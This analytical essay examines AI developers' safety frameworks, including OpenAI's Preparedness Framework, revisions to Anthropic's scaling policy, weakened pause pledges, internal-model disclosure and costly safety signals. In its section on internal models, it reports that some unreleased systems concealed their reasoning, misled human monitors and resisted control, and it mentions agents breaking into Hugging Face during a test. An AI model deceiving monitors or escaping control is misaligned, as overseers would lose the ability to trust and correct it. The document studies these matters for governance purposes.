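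A developer determined not to find the capability would be unlikely to have behaved this way. But honest reporting was easier here than it could have been. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved, but after that it would have been hard to play down the next model's hacking abilities. The delay was also short. On 1 September, OpenAI announced both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August. In the terms of the example, OpenAI skipped less than one release, well within the range where reporting benefits the developer. There is not yet a case that shows what a developer does when the halt would last a year.

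The framework was also changing. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it in mid-August 2026, when Astra was at or near that level. A developer in that position decides what the threshold requires while knowing what it would have to give up under each option.

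Two changes would weaken the incentive to avoid finding a capability. First, a framework can require precautions unless the developer shows that the capability is absent, so that a weak test triggers the same response as a bad result. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement came close to this. Second, a framework can use a measure that developers already track routinely during training. OpenAI has proposed basing shared limits partly on one such measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

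### Promises that depend on rivals

The April 2025 framework also contains an escape clause. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements for that kind of capability. It may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

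OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post introducing the framework, mentioned only rivals that release such a system. The framework itself also covers rivals that develop one without releasing it, a broader trigger that is much harder for outsiders to confirm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause, among other parts of the update, drew criticism.

The requirement to acknowledge an adjustment publicly matters because it shows readers when to trust a developer's reports. Suppose a similar clause covered OpenAI's reporting, and readers expected a rival to trigger it 40% of the time. The promise would then bind 60% of the time. That was just too little for readers to accept any model in the earlier example, where they could not tell when the promise was binding. If OpenAI announced each exception, readers could ignore its reports during the exception and trust them otherwise.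 If those reports were fully honest, readers would accept 36 models in every 100 instead of none.

Requiring safeguards "more protective" than the rival's is a weaker protection. If several careful developers have this clause and one careless developer has no framework at all, the others need only exceed the careless developer's safeguards. The condition about overall risk is what prevents a large drop in safeguards, and OpenAI assesses that condition itself.

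The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger limits. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had retreated from its own. Anthropic had replaced its pledge to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors.

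Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its seven reviewers share that concern. This is a reason to treat the grades with caution, but it matters less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

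The reasons the pledges weakened are less clear. The companies were revising their frameworks as models grew more capable and as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. They may also have weakened the pledges partly because they had learned which promises they could carry out. The clauses about competitors are the clearest sign of commercial pressure, since they make a safety rule depend on what rivals do.

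Pauses have continued despite weaker pledges. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September and said this hurt its competitive position. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. These pauses deserve credit, but they don't show what either company would do if stopping meant permanently losing the lead.

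### Would halting alone make anyone safer?

Developers have a serious reply to complaints about weakened pledges, which is that if one company stops and the others carry on, the world may be no safer. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its framework, saying that a rival's release without safeguards could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

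Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and each of its four rivals' models has a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 8.7%. If the careful developer halts and the rivals change nothing, that chance falls to 7.8%. But the rivals may rush to win its customers, or use weaker safeguards because nobody is setting a better example. If each rival's risk rises above about 2.25%, halting raises the total risk.

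The reply can therefore be right, but it depends on how rivals would react, and the developer making that estimate wants to continue. For the reply to hold, the developer must also be considerably more careful than its rivals. If its own model carried a 4% risk, each rival's risk would have to rise from 2% to about 3% before halting did any harm.

Even if a developer is right that stopping would not help, that does not justify testing less thoroughly or withholding the result. The developer could report that its model has crossed the threshold and explain why it is going ahead anyway. Readers could then decide what to do about the model. Separating the promise to report from the promise to halt would also make developers less tempted to avoid finding the capability, because a bad result would no longer automatically mean giving up several releases.

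Every developer can make the same argument, so all of them may continue even if all would prefer a common halt. Several have said they would support one. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms each can verify. None of the companies has committed to stopping first, and their proposals don't define what would start or end a pause.

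In a post from around the beginning of December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they want the standards to ensure that companies don't suffer for putting safety first. That would address the problem directly, because a developer loses much less by halting when its rivals have to halt too. But InfoCom notes that the post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

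### Models that stay inside the company

A promise to publish a safety report with each release doesn't cover a model that the developer uses but doesn't release. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to some agents that only its employees use, but its commitment to publish covers only "major deployments". In the accompanying post, OpenAI promised to publish findings with each frontier model release. A developer can keep that promise while using its most capable model to write code and produce training data for months without any public report.

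Both leading companies have had capable models that they had not released. In August 2026, Anthropic's periodic risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Readers learned of the model because Anthropic's risk reports don't depend on a launch. In September, OpenAI said that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had found a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A promise to publish a system card at launch would not have required OpenAI to disclose any safety information about that model before its release.

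A model can do harm before its public release because it may have access to the company's code, its security systems and the training of its successors. Outside testing can also come late. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its external evaluations relate to internal use, and OpenAI said outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use within the company.

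If the model line in the earlier example has a 10% chance of turning unsafe at each step, and the internal model is three steps ahead of the last one known to be safe, a reader should put the chance that the internal model is unsafe at 27%. Reading the public model's system card more closely would not reduce that figure.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose reports that don't depend on releases. They include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, evaluation or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. A developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The report would cover the models' capabilities, what staff use them for, the safeguards and who oversees them. Four items come first:

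- which worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and how it plans to respond;
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones;
- what safeguards are in place;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The 90-day limit is a useful backstop but too slow to rely on. A company that improves its internal model every month could improve it three times between reports. The rule about significant changes should catch this, but only if the developer recognises such a change and admits it. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports or file them improperly.

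Companies could address concerns about secrecy by giving the public summaries and showing regulators and trusted evaluators the details that could help a competitor or an attacker. Pressure to publish may still discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, for fear of having to disclose what it finds. A threshold that triggers burdensome requirements creates the same incentive. Confidential review only partly reduces it, since a regulator may also act on bad news.

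Charnock and colleagues argue less convincingly that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their published frameworks leave a written record. A record deters lying only if someone later learns the truth. If outsiders can't use the model and their chance of finding a fault halves from the 60% assumed earlier, d drops from 21% to about 10%, well below the 19% needed to make honest reporting worthwhile. They do recognise that such reports are hard to verify, and they point to a promising exception in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

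In November 2026, employees, rather than official reports, gave the public a rare look at internal models. Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some unreleased systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*, the sources also described tests in which staff struggled, and sometimes failed, to control the systems. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that these systems were reportedly far more capable than the public ones.

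These accounts are anonymous and don't show how common the behaviour was or which models were involved. But neither company dismissed the concern in its reported reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that some employees were also debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies altogether. That could protect the public from misuse, but a disclosure policy based on releases would no longer cover the most capable models, and a developer could avoid publishing a troubling result by not launching the model. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Its safety review before internal use would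 be a natural point to require a report, since the developer has just assessed the model and does not yet depend on it.

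## Writing thresholds and revision clauses: the case of Anthropic's scaling policy

Anyone drafting a safety framework has to decide how much to settle in advance. A fixed rule protects a developer from being tempted to proceed anyway later, but the drafter has to write it before knowing what the next models can do. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The larger revisions mostly gave the company more freedom, and it explained enough of them for other drafters to learn from. The numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative.

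### Why a minimum can beat a fixed rule

Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied this choice in a 2006 paper about saving. People expect to learn later how badly they need money, so they have reason to leave the decision open, but they also expect to be tempted to overspend, so they have reason to limit their choices in advance. Nobody else can verify how great the need is, so a savings rule can't depend on it. The paper shows that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, and gives the conditions under which no other restriction is needed.

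A delay before release works much the same way. Suppose a model has crossed a capability threshold, and making it safe will take from 0 to 12 months, with every length equally likely. When the time comes, only the developer knows how long is needed, and commercial pressure makes it want to wait less than it should. The policy can fix the delay at six months, leave it to the developer, or set a minimum and let the developer wait longer. The table gives the typical gap, in months, between the delay the model needed and the delay it got (the square root of the average squared error).

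| Pressure shortens the delay by | Fixed six months | Developer decides | Best minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 (minimum of 1 month) |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 (minimum of 3 months) |
| 6 months | 3.5 | 4.9 | 3.5 (minimum of 6 months) |

When pressure is weak, letting the developer act on what it learns later does far more good than protecting it against temptation, but when pressure is strong, a rule that doesn't depend on the facts does better than the developer's own choice. In the middle row, under a three-month minimum, a model that needed no delay waits three months, but a model that needed four months waits three instead of one. With six months of pressure, no developer would choose to wait longer than the minimum, so the minimum becomes a fixed rule.

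The table counts a wasted month as no worse than a missing one. If a missing month could lead to a catastrophe, the minimum should be higher. The example also depends on somebody enforcing the rule. A company can rewrite its own policy, so how firmly any minimum holds depends on the procedure for changing it.

### How the pause pledge loosened

Anthropic's 2023 policy was the first framework of its kind from an AI company. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready before a model reached it, Anthropic would pause.

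Anthropic's scaling policy included an exception from the start. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, trace how it changed. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence.

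The second version, in October 2024, widened this clause considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could trigger the clause, and a competitive industry will usually have one. The clause was in a footnote, while the executive summary described the pledge in absolute terms as late as May 2025. Many readers took the pledge to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

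The same revision relaxed the testing rules. Anthropic explains most of these changes in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it says, the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of well. It stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt without human help, because it had decided that the levels of this ability it first considered didn't call for them. It also replaced tests specified in advance with an argument that the model was far enough from each threshold, because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

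These are good reasons, and they reflect the kind of later learning the 2006 paper describes. But specifying tests in advance also lets readers notice when a developer drops one, and the new approach removed that check.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research into two. It also withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

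In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threat came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) than through theft.

That may well be right, but Anthropic first put the ASL-3 protections into effect that same month, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had corrected a badly drawn standard or lowered one it was about to miss. Staff also disagreed about the standard. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, later wrote that some colleagues had thought it was meant to stop even technical employees with authorised access, a goal he considered unrealistic in the time available.

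### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies this by arguing that a developer that stops alone may not make anyone safer and would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

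The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model moved to the industry list, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Williams and Freund point out that the update lowered no existing safeguard. For future safeguards, Anthropic used to promise strong protections but allow itself to lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now promises weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

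Most of the new duties concern publication. The policy made the periodic risk reports compulsory, at intervals of three to six months. They must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but need to cover internal models only if these pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. Anthropic must say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it believes that rivals' models make its own contribution small. If that comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

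Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls them "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method for breaking its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months before the target date. Outsiders' findings were a good standard to use, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

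The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if two conditions are met. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Second, the company's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust believes the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusion. Anthropic hopes to make such reviews routine, and METR reviewed part of the February report although the policy didn't require it.

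Two conditional promises to delay remain, both for highly capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. That delay lasts until Anthropic matches them.

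Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, or if Anthropic merely lacks strong enough evidence about its rivals. Suppose it has four rivals and an 80% chance of getting strong enough evidence about each, independently of the others. It will have that evidence about all four only 41% of the time. A drafter who wanted the promise to apply more often could reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer delays unless it can show that a specific rival is going ahead without protection.

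### Four more revisions in 134 days

Anthropic changed version 3.0 four times by early July.

| Version | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| 3.1, 2 April | Reworked the threshold for automated AI research, and added that Anthropic may pause even when no promise requires it |
| 3.2, 29 April | Let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
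| 3.4, 8 July | Reworked the threshold for automated AI research again, required the company to disclose each redaction, and limited guaranteed access to the unredacted report to at least 200 employees |

Not all the revisions favoured the company, since the trust gained real powers in April. The research threshold shows how hard it is to define a dangerous capability. By July, the threshold would be crossed if Anthropic's models were able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so models scale up ninefold. At double the rate, one year brings two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

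Automation that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere does not cross the threshold. If progress would have dropped to half its old pace and AI tools restored it, AI would be doubling the speed of research, but Anthropic would not count this because the trend might continue without accelerating. The new wording is easier to check in one respect, since outsiders can measure the overall pace of progress. But they can't observe what the pace would have been without AI, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

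### Karnofsky's case against the old pledge

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Writing in a personal capacity, he said he had pushed for the change for about a year.

He had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the most dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards were on course to be good enough. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, and he saw little public benefit to offset that damage. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. But his account of feeling this pressure from inside the company raises the same concern as the previous section's break-point calculation.

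The safeguards for those thresholds were also unachievable in time. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross the thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers by then without a pause that could last years or restrictions with much the same effect. He thinks a promise motivates people best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. The old policy's promise to make models resistant to jailbreaks worked this way. It required work from many parts of the company, and staff did it partly because everyone knew Anthropic had promised it.

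He also did not expect a pause to alert others to the danger, because there is a wide gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show that it is high. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that paused at such a point would look alarmist and that its rivals would take its place.

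Critics asked why Anthropic dropped the pledge instead of keeping it and using the escape clause when necessary. Karnofsky replied that this would have left staff with two incompatible plans and taught other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He conceded that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning and that nothing in the new policy forces the risk reports to be good. He is counting on outsiders to compare companies' reports.

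### The people who had relied on it

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this made it harder to trust the company and for AI developers and governments to coordinate. The post also thanked Anthropic for saying so in advance, since it was not going to keep the promises anyway. The two judgements are compatible. Someone who had chosen an employer or supported the company because of the pledge lost something in February, even if version 3.0 is the better policy.

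In a follow-up under the same title, thezvi assessed the new text by itself and concluded, "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." Since the company can change the contents at any time, readers have to rely on trust. The post cites Peter Wildeford, who argued that if Anthropic doesn't meet its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed. Another critic, aysja, used the company's own defence against it, arguing that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure a capability accurately when the result might trigger a pause, that is a bad sign for self-governance too.

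aysja's objection is hard to answer. The pressure Karnofsky describes comes from the cost of a bad result, and the pause pledge was only one source of that cost. A finding that a model is dangerous can still delay a launch, alarm customers or invite regulation. Dropping the pledge lowers the pressure without removing it.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and invoked the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the pledge, explain why and offer something in return. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they saw dropping the pledge as a smaller loss than other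 critics did.

They still had serious worries. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. They also thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, since Anthropic itself argues that no company can solve the problem alone. They thought it could have promised more unilaterally too, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They expected the company to go on "grading its own homework" for now.

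### More honest, or only less consequential?

Removing a penalty for reporting bad news can make reports more honest but leave people less protected. Suppose 40 of 100 models cross a dangerous threshold. If the developer has pledged to pause such models, it admits to 10 and pauses all of them. Without the pledge, it admits to all 40 but chooses to pause only 5. The pledge therefore stops more dangerous models, unless someone else acts on the reports. Regulators or customers would have to stop more than 5 of the other 35 models for removing the pledge to protect people better. If the developer had admitted to and paused 20 models under the pledge, they would have to stop more than 15.

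Readers learn more without the pledge. With it, 90 models would carry no warning, even though a third of them would have crossed the threshold. But Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying release would cause the same reaction as a pause. If they are right, readers will not act on much of what they learn.

Karnofsky says Anthropic made no unreasonable calls. If he is right, the old pledge hadn't yet made any report dishonest, and dropping it would benefit only future reports. He may be too generous, since people under pressure don't always notice how it affects their judgement.

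The reports published since February provide a little evidence. METR found the February edition's case on automated research inadequate, so removing the penalty did not immediately produce a well-supported argument. However, Anthropic must have done part of the work on that edition while the old policy was still in force.

The August edition looks more candid because it admits that the bioweapon filters were missing. The new policy requires Anthropic to review its previous report and disclose where its practice has departed from it, which should catch faults like this one. The same admission would probably have been more awkward under the old policy, which made the safeguards a condition of deploying the model. Anthropic also acknowledges, as a limitation of its analysis, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

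But two reports aren't enough to separate the effect of the new policy from everything else that changed. Anthropic's models became more capable between February and August, so the company would have had more bad news to report even if it were no more honest than before. Anthropic also had more practice writing these reports, and more people were reading them closely.

A tougher test came in November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. It also relays a claim by CASRAI, a research-administration body, that by 10 November the wording in Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator had changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met" the company's own threshold for greatly accelerated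 AI development. Techkoll's article is AI-written and second-hand, so its details may be unreliable.

If the report is accurate, it supports Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic announced this finding within months of adopting the new policy, whereas the old policy would have made the consequences extremely burdensome for the company. The report also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic kept redefining the threshold to avoid crossing it.

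The announcement is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, though. A company that misleads investors in a share offering risks legal action, so Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose this in the filing that it would not have had in a risk report. Investors may also have liked the news. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and signed its statement condemning the company that week, alleges that Anthropic tells potential investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage. An admission that a safeguard failed, like the one about the missing filters, is stronger evidence of honesty because it has no value as advertising.

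On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless stopped general releases of new advanced models, on top of the six-week training delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly. He had just written in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

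The pause doesn't show that risk reports lead to action, because Amodei said that no safety or security risk had prompted the training delay.

The pause does raise the question of how much pausing costs a developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, even as it faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community. One day's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky feared. But if investors will tolerate a short pause, a developer could afford to promise one.

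### Clauses that would make the next revision easier to trust

Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must record the differences in a change log and publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it can weaken a promise without advance warning.

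A notice period would help most against short-lived temptation. Suppose a weaker rule gives the developer one unit of benefit at each ordinary release, and the developer values each release's benefit at 90% of the one before. A permanent change is worth 10 units if it starts at once and 7.3 if it is delayed by three releases, so a developer with a lasting reason to change the rule will still go ahead. A developer that only wants to get one awkward model out gains nothing, because that model comes out under the old rule. This is close to the 2006 paper's standard for a good rule, since the notice period deters changes driven by temptation but still allows changes based on learning.

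The notice should apply only to changes that weaken the policy, so that a developer can fix a dangerous gap the same day. Somebody then has to decide which changes those are. Anthropic described version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory" while noting substantive changes to a threshold, and version 3.4 improved disclosure of redactions while reducing the number of staff guaranteed a full report. It would be better to classify each change separately and have a body such as the trust decide, because the executives who propose a change will usually see it as an improvement.

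Publishing reasons takes little effort, and Anthropic already does it for most changes. Published reasons are useful because later events can prove them wrong. For instance, the argument for leaving insiders out of the security standard depends on theft being a less likely route than jailbreaks, and a serious theft by an employee would undermine it. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, without explanation. They guessed that Anthropic now thought these unlikely to cause a catastrophe. After the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity, it would be useful for readers to know the actual reason.

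A large developer is always testing some model, so a literal ban on weakening the rules during testing would mean the policy could never be weakened. The drafter can instead tie each model to the version in force when its training began, while letting the developer follow a later version if it is stricter. This rule would have settled the doubt about May 2025, because any model already in training then would have had to meet the older security standard.

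A threshold sometimes needs to change sooner because it measures the wrong thing. The developer could then report the model's result against both the old and new versions. Anthropic changed its research and weapons thresholds between the February and August reports. If a model falls below both versions of a threshold, the change made no difference to it. If it falls between them, readers know to ask about the change.

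Some of Anthropic's conditions are easy to check from outside. Anyone can see whether a risk report has appeared within six months, and any employee who counts can find out whether 200 people received the full text. Nobody outside can check whether the company has a "significant lead", whether a report is "significantly redacted" in its leaders' judgement, or whether they did "strongly consider" a pause. Vague terms like these have a proper use where the drafter can't foresee the circumstances, but they shouldn't decide whether the most important promises apply. The proposals by Williams and Freund, such as board approval before releasing any model above a set capability level, would leave a record that an auditor could inspect. (Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate compliance document.)

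Anthropic has also announced a rule that closely resembles the minimum in the 2006 paper. It will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, and it can wait longer if it finds a problem. Two weeks may be too short, but the rule doesn't depend on what rivals do or on how anyone judges the evidence. An evaluator with access to the company's logs could confirm compliance by comparing the date training finished with the date the model was first used for that research. Amodei announced the rule in an essay. Writing it into the policy would at least mean that any later change appeared in the change log.

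## Choosing signals that an unsafe developer would not copy

A careless developer can make all the same safety statements as a careful one. To show readers that it is careful, a developer can do something that a careless rival would find too expensive to imitate. Economists call this a separating signal, and Michael Spence worked out the condition for one in 1973, using the example of education. A degree can show an employer that a graduate is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would find the course too hard to be worth the higher wage.

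A safety signal is credible only if a safe developer gains more from being believed than it loses by sending the signal, while an unsafe developer would lose more than it gains. The worked numbers in this section are illustrative.

Suppose that being believed is worth 50 to a developer, and that opening its model to outside testers costs 10 in staff time and delay. If the testers find a serious fault, the developer loses another 100, including the trust it forfeits. A safe developer comes out 40 ahead. The outcome for an unsafe developer depends on how likely the testers are to find a serious fault.

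| Chance that testers find an unsafe developer's fault | Its expected cost | Its net gain from opening up | Who opens up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 80 | −30 | only safe developers |
| 40% | 50 | 0 | unsafe developers are indifferent |
| 30% | 40 | 10 | safe and unsafe developers |

If testers catch 70% of unsafe models, only developers of safe models let them in, so that decision shows that a model is safe before the testers report anything. If testers catch only 30%, unsafe developers let them in too, and readers must rely on the test results alone. In the running example, testers would then clear all 60 safe models and 28 of the 40 unsafe ones. A cleared model would have a 68% chance of being safe, which is below the 80% that readers require.

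A developer can make the signal work again by raising either the penalty for a serious finding or the cost of opening up. At 30% detection, unsafe developers will not copy the signal if the penalty is more than 133, or if the cost of opening up rises from 10 to more than 20. The larger penalty is usually better, because a safe developer pays it only if the testers are mistaken, while every safe developer pays the higher cost of opening up.

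The signal can also stop working because trust becomes more valuable. If a more capable model raises the value of being believed to 100, an expected loss of 80 no longer deters an unsafe developer, even with the better testers. But a safe developer can't keep making the signal more demanding indefinitely. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, notes that undemanding signals require no real change in behaviour, while demanding ones may be incompatible with competitive success.

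### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts costly signals into four kinds, by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in 2023, and its examples are in the last column. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses them to examine how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

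| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | later | the sender pays nothing | a public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | now | none | building test facilities |
| Instalment costs | later | none | continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | now | the sender recovers some or all of the cost | investing in models that are easier to interpret |

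Patell and Guest conclude that a state can't use sunk or instalment costs to show that it is restrained. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted, because trust gives it time to become dominant, so it will accept any of these costs that a restrained state would accept.

Tying hands can work in a different way, by making the penalty for breaking a promise larger than the gain, so that even an aggressive state will keep it. Its rivals still don't know what kind of state they face, but this matters less because both kinds keep the promise. Reducible costs can have a similar effect, with money at stake instead of reputation. Both signals fail if powerful AI makes the gain from breaking the promise enormous.

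This applies only partly to companies. An aggressive state is willing to make a promise because it can avoid the penalty by keeping its word. A developer whose model is already unsafe can avoid the penalty for falsely calling it safe only by not making the claim. Penalties can therefore separate safe models from unsafe ones, even though they don't separate aggressive states from others. But a developer that promises future conduct, such as publishing every test result, is in much the same position as a state.

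Sunk costs may also be better signals for companies than the earlier verdict suggests. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, explain that a signal can separate two kinds of sender even if it costs both the same, provided that one gains more from sending it. Suppose customers' trust is worth 10 a month. A safe model keeps it for ten months, but an unsafe one loses it after three, when customers discover the fault. Spending 50 on a testing laboratory to win that trust is worthwhile for the safe developer, which gains 100, but not for the unsafe one, which gains 30. The signal works only for faults that customers will soon notice. A rare but catastrophic fault may stay hidden for the whole life of the product, and then both developers gain the same from being trusted.

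Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow, where a third party would hold them and return them only if the state kept its promise. They worry that a state with overwhelming power could take the assets back. An AI company would find that much harder, at least for now, because it is subject to courts.

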